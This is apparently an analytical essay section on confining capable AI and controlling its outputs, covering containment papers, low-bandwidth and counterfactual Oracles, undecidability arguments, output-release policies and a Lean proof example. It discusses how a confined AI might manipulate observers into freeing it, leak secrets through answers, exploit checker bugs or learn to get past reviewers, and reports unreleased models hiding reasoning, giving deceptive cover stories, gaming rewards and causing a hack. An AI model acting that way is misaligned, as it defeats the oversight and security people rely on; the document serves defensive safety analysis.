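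An answer may rest on a document that its author later corrects or withdraws. Alpay and Alpay found that the system they studied compares the version of the evidence when it restores an earlier answer, but not when it publishes a new one, so it could publish an approved answer after its evidence had been withdrawn. Agent libOS ties an approval to the versions of the sources used, so approval of a patient count would lapse as soon as anyone updated one of the records behind it. In a busy hospital that could happen before the reply went out, and the reviewer would have to approve the count again even if it was still 37.

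## Applying declassification to a confined, capable AI

Engineers wrote these approval rules for agents that handle email, payments and code. Researchers have made related proposals for much more capable AI, which may be cleverer than the people who approve its output. They would confine the AI and use only its answers.

### Containers for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how developers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they pictured as at least as capable as a person. Developers need tests to learn how such a system behaves, but the tests may be dangerous. The paper describes a container that must block unintended input and output channels, keep the system from altering its own logs, and make every run repeatable, with all randomness coming from a recorded seed.

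Repeatability would also help in testing information flow. A tester could run the model twice with the same seed, changing only one patient's diagnosis between runs. If the output changes, the model violates noninterference. If it doesn't, the tester has learnt about only that pair of inputs, and even 1,000 patients with one yes-or-no diagnosis each allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of records.

Babcock and colleagues classify containers by how much they burden the developer. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do. Allowing the AI to give only a few multiple-choice answers counts as heavy containment. They consider this restriction effective but expect it to make the AI much less useful and harder to study.

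A follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), expects developers in a competitive race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. It treats containment as a temporary measure that lets developers test an AI until they can make one that is safe without a container.

A container deals with what Lampson called covert channels. It leaves open which answers people should accept through the legitimate one.

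### Oracles with few possible answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is perfectly contained. They also assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its reward is highest if it gets free, and at least one possible answer would lead people to free it. An Oracle that maximises its reward would give that answer. *Oracle paper*, an online post about their designs, compares the problem to one in cryptography, with Alice wanting an answer from her Oracle without it passing key information to an eavesdropper, Eve.

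A low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no". For more general answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

Safe answers can become unsafe when combined. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but they would then read a 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if someone can verify the first half and reward the first Oracle before the second one runs. For the same reason, an Oracle's reward must depend on one answer at a time.

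Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an answer safe if it won't lead to the Oracle's release. A list can pass that test and still leak a diagnosis, since a strategic sender can do a lot of harm with one bit.

### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

The counterfactual Oracle restricts the reward instead of the answer. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many flu patients it will admit next month.

1. The Oracle writes down a prediction.
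2. A random process occasionally hides the prediction from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the month to end, compares the prediction with the real number and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the Oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the prediction.

Let F be the real number, o the prediction and E the event of an erasure. If the reward after an erasure is −(F − o)², its expected value is

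−Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)²,

where 𝔼 stands for the average. The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the Oracle does best by predicting 𝔼[F | E], the number to expect if nobody reads its answer. An answer that manipulates people gains nothing, because the Oracle gets a reward only when no person sees the answer.

The design relies on the equation

𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E] for every o,

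which closely resembles noninterference, since changing the answer doesn't change the expected outcome that determines the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the reward. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning.

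Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A network rewarded for accurate published predictions could have predicted 10.5, and publishing that would have raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

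The counterfactual answer is therefore often wrong about the real world, but it may be the more useful one. If the Oracle predicts 40 flu patients and the hospital responds by vaccinating people, perhaps only 25 will need a bed, but the hospital needed the prediction of 40 to decide to vaccinate.

This design rules out many questions. The hospital could ask whether a treatment works only if it were willing to test it after an erasure, without having seen the prediction. It also must not ask a second Oracle an erased question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Contest*, an online call for good questions to ask such systems, acknowledges that users can't ask whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms.

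The counterfactual Oracle addresses influence but not confidentiality. If the Oracle has read the patient records, one person's diagnosis could change its forecast from 40 to 41. The design also works only if training produces a model that pursues the intended reward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual Oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that nobody knows how to train a model to ignore all the consequences of its predictions.

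### Whether confinement is possible at all

A perfectly sealed AI would be pointless because people have to observe an AI to get anything from it, and whatever they observe affects what they do next. If the AI were intelligent enough and knew enough about its observers, it might influence them into giving it more access. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) therefore calls limits on an AI's capabilities temporary at best for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His work with Babcock likewise offers containers for testing only.

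Declassification starts from the first part of this argument, that some information has to get out. But how much an AI can achieve with one permitted answer depends on the answer's form.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, tried to prove that containment is mathematically impossible. Suppose a program called Harm could determine whether running any program on any input would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

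To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a system could run any program and that its input is as complex as the world. They consider the objection that engineers do verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and answer that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, whereas developers need to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024)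 also disputes how Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a general result about which properties of programs no checker can decide.

The most useful reply for release points comes from Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, so they filter its output instead. A step limit ensures that the model always stops. A "judge" program then examines the output, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. Every released output is therefore one the judge accepts, whatever the model is. They say the difficult part is defining the judge.

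A judge that only has to check whether an answer is a number from 1 to 32 can be written in one line of code. The hospital can recognise a permitted answer without predicting anything about the model, so the undecidability proof doesn't apply to this check. But nobody knows how to write a judge that decides whether a ten-page report will harm anyone who reads it. Melo and colleagues add that a guarantee about one output doesn't automatically extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop, which is another case of the problem of combined answers.

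### Where programs and models differ

A compiler can check a program for information flow because every line has a defined meaning. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and no typing rule can usefully label what they compute. Engineers can therefore check only the trusted code that handles the model's inputs and outputs.

A guarantee about the boundary is useful because it holds for any model weights, including those of future models. However, strict rules have to treat even a genuine count as if it were a coded message.

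The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for readable code. The most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a deceptive cover story, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources.

A guarantee about the boundary also depends on the underlying computer behaving as the programming language specifies. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues found that every major product for isolating programs had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

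The attacker in information-flow research is usually an outsider, but here the attacker may be the confined model, which already has the secrets. The theory can represent such an attacker, but it then forbids declassifying or endorsing anything the model derives from the secrets (Theorem 6.3 of the 2017 paper on nonmalleable information flow).

Training creates a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary attacker code. Mills describes how models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails. If the hospital rewarded its model whenever a reviewer approved an answer, it could train the model to get past the reviewer. The hospital should keep the reviewer's decisions out of training, or use a check that only a correct answer can pass. But developers have some influence over what a model pursues, which they don't have over a human attacker,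 and the counterfactual Oracle is an attempt to use that influence.

Finally, released text can influence what its readers do, whereas the theory treats a public output as a value that someone learns. A doctor who changes a prescription after reading a model's advice has endorsed that advice, even though no program ran an endorse operation. Given the evidence that AI can be more persuasive than experts, an answer needs an integrity check even when it contains no secrets and only people will read it.

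### Six forms of output

The table covers the case where nobody can vouch for the model's aims. If the model has also read secrets, a size-based release policy restricts how much can leak but doesn't make the output nonmalleable.

| Output | Release policy | Endorsement check | Useful work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One answer per question, sent at a fixed time | People confirm beforehand that acting on either answer is acceptable. | Screening, deciding whether to go ahead | One harmful fact, or a wrong answer that looks like a right one |
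| Item from a fixed list | People write the list before the model answers. | People vet every item. | Choosing an experiment, a supplier or a diagnosis code | A poor choice, or choices that are harmful together |
| Number | Fixed range and precision, with noise if the number depends on secrets | Trusted code recalculates it, or people compare it with the outcome later. | Forecasts, counts and estimates | A signal in the digits, or a forecast that changes events |
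| Machine-checked proof | People fix the statement first. Only the verdict leaves if the model knows secrets. | Several independent checkers accept the proof. | Mathematics, verifying software | A badly chosen statement, a faulty checker, or signals in a published proof |
| Program | The program stays inside and only limited results leave, or it leaves after review. | A proof that it meets a fixed specification, plus tests | Software, data analysis | Harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't cover |
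| Free text | Only from a model that has read no secrets, unless the owner accepts a leak of thousands of bits | Experts review it, and a second model may veto it. | Explanations, advice, research reports | Persuasion, subtle errors and hidden signals |

Towards the bottom of the table, the work generally becomes more valuable and the checks less conclusive. Proofs are the exception, since a computer can check every line of a proof even when there are millions. This helps with programs only if someone can write down what the program should do. Tools are making proofs about programs easier. For example, Lean's website lists Aeneas, which removes the need to reason about memory when verifying many Rust programs.

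### Choosing a research project from a list

Suppose the hospital wants to fund one of 32 proposed research projects and asks a confined model to choose. Staff number the projects, and trusted code accepts only a number from 1 to 32. If the model returns anything else, or nothing by the deadline, the code substitutes project 1, as in Melo and colleagues' design. Outsiders therefore never see a refusal as a 33rd outcome, and the choice carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

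Those 5 bits can't reveal anything about patients if the model has read only the proposals. A good choice may also depend on whether a project can find enough participants, so trusted code can count the eligible patients for each project and declassify the counts for the model to read.

For the endorsement check, an ethics committee reviews all 32 projects before the model chooses. The worst the model can do with one choice is pick the least useful project the committee found acceptable.

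The hospital also needs a way to tell whether the model chooses well. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the Oracle's choice alongside a randomly picked project, and basing the reward on how much better the Oracle's choice turns out. The hospital should announce the two projects without saying which one the model chose. Otherwise, staff and donors might favour the model's choice and make it succeed.

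Hiding the model's choice among two also reduces the leak. There are 496 possible pairs, and each one has a probability of 1/31 if it contains the model's choice and zero otherwise. By the formula of Braun and colleagues, the announcement can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret by at most

496 × 1/31 = 16,

which is 4 bits instead of 5. The hospital pays for this with a second grant.

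Repeated choices are the main remaining risk. Two drug trials may each be acceptable, but the drugs may interact if the same patients join both. Two choices from the list allow 1,024 sequences, and ten allow about 10¹⁵, so the committee can't review them all in advance and would have to compare each new choice with the projects already under way. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's stricter rule, the hospital would have to finish judging one choice before asking for the next, which could take years for a medical trial.

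### Releasing a proof

A proof can contain far more useful work than a number from 1 to 32. Suppose an AI company wants its confined model to prove a theorem. People fix the statement in advance, as with the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent checkers then examine the proof.

The source of a Lean proof can contain code that runs when someone compiles it, so a company that distrusts the model should treat the source like any other untrusted program. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an export of the proof that contained only data, so any malicious code in the source couldn't interfere with the checkers.

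The company also has to check the proof's assumptions, because a proof that added a false axiom could prove anything. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model found the proof, so it helped that other people repeated them.

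The checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people found a cluster of bugs in Lean's central checker and in others. Some worried that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner calls the worry theoretical, since he hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He responded by creating con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result. A second checker, con-ron, has a similar proof. Both guarantees are relative to set theory, and they hold only if the computer running the checker works correctly.

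Once the proof passes, the company can release either the verdict or the whole text. A verdict released at a fixed time carries one bit. It is also safer than an ordinary "yes" because the model can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checkers fail, though it can still withhold a proof. But outsiders have to trust the company's report, and mathematicians learn nothing about why the theorem is true. Publishing the text solves both problems but gives the model a very large channel, so publication makes sense only if the model has had no access to secrets.

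Neither option settles whether the result should be made public. A correct theorem might reveal a weakness in the encryption that protects hospital records. Someone has to consider this risk before giving the model the statement, because once the verdict is public, other people will know that a proof exists and may look for one themselves.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some think training should stop altogether. One idea is to keep the models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

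Each such product would be a release point, and how well it protected outsiders would depend on the form of its output. Mathematics is the easiest case, and an unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some scientific work, such as choosing the next experiment or forecasting its result, fits the middle of the table. Business customers mostly want programs and free text, for which the checks are weakest. A product that passed on the model's long answers would give outsiders much of what a public release would, though the company could monitor its use and switch it off.

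An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees also read the model's output, and a company that runs its model's code on its own computers is endorsing untrusted output. There therefore has to be a release point between the model and the staff as well as between the company and the public. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an internal model isn't necessarily confined. Her sources describe the strongest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. A release policy controls only what passes through the release point, so it can't make up for failed containment.

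Both companies told Mills that safety work could slow their releases, but some employees fear that executives will put profits first. Babcock and colleagues' prediction about competitive races applies especially to internal use, because a company's own researchers get the most from a model when it writes long explanations and working code. Limiting the model to verdicts and choices from a list would directly slow the company's research.
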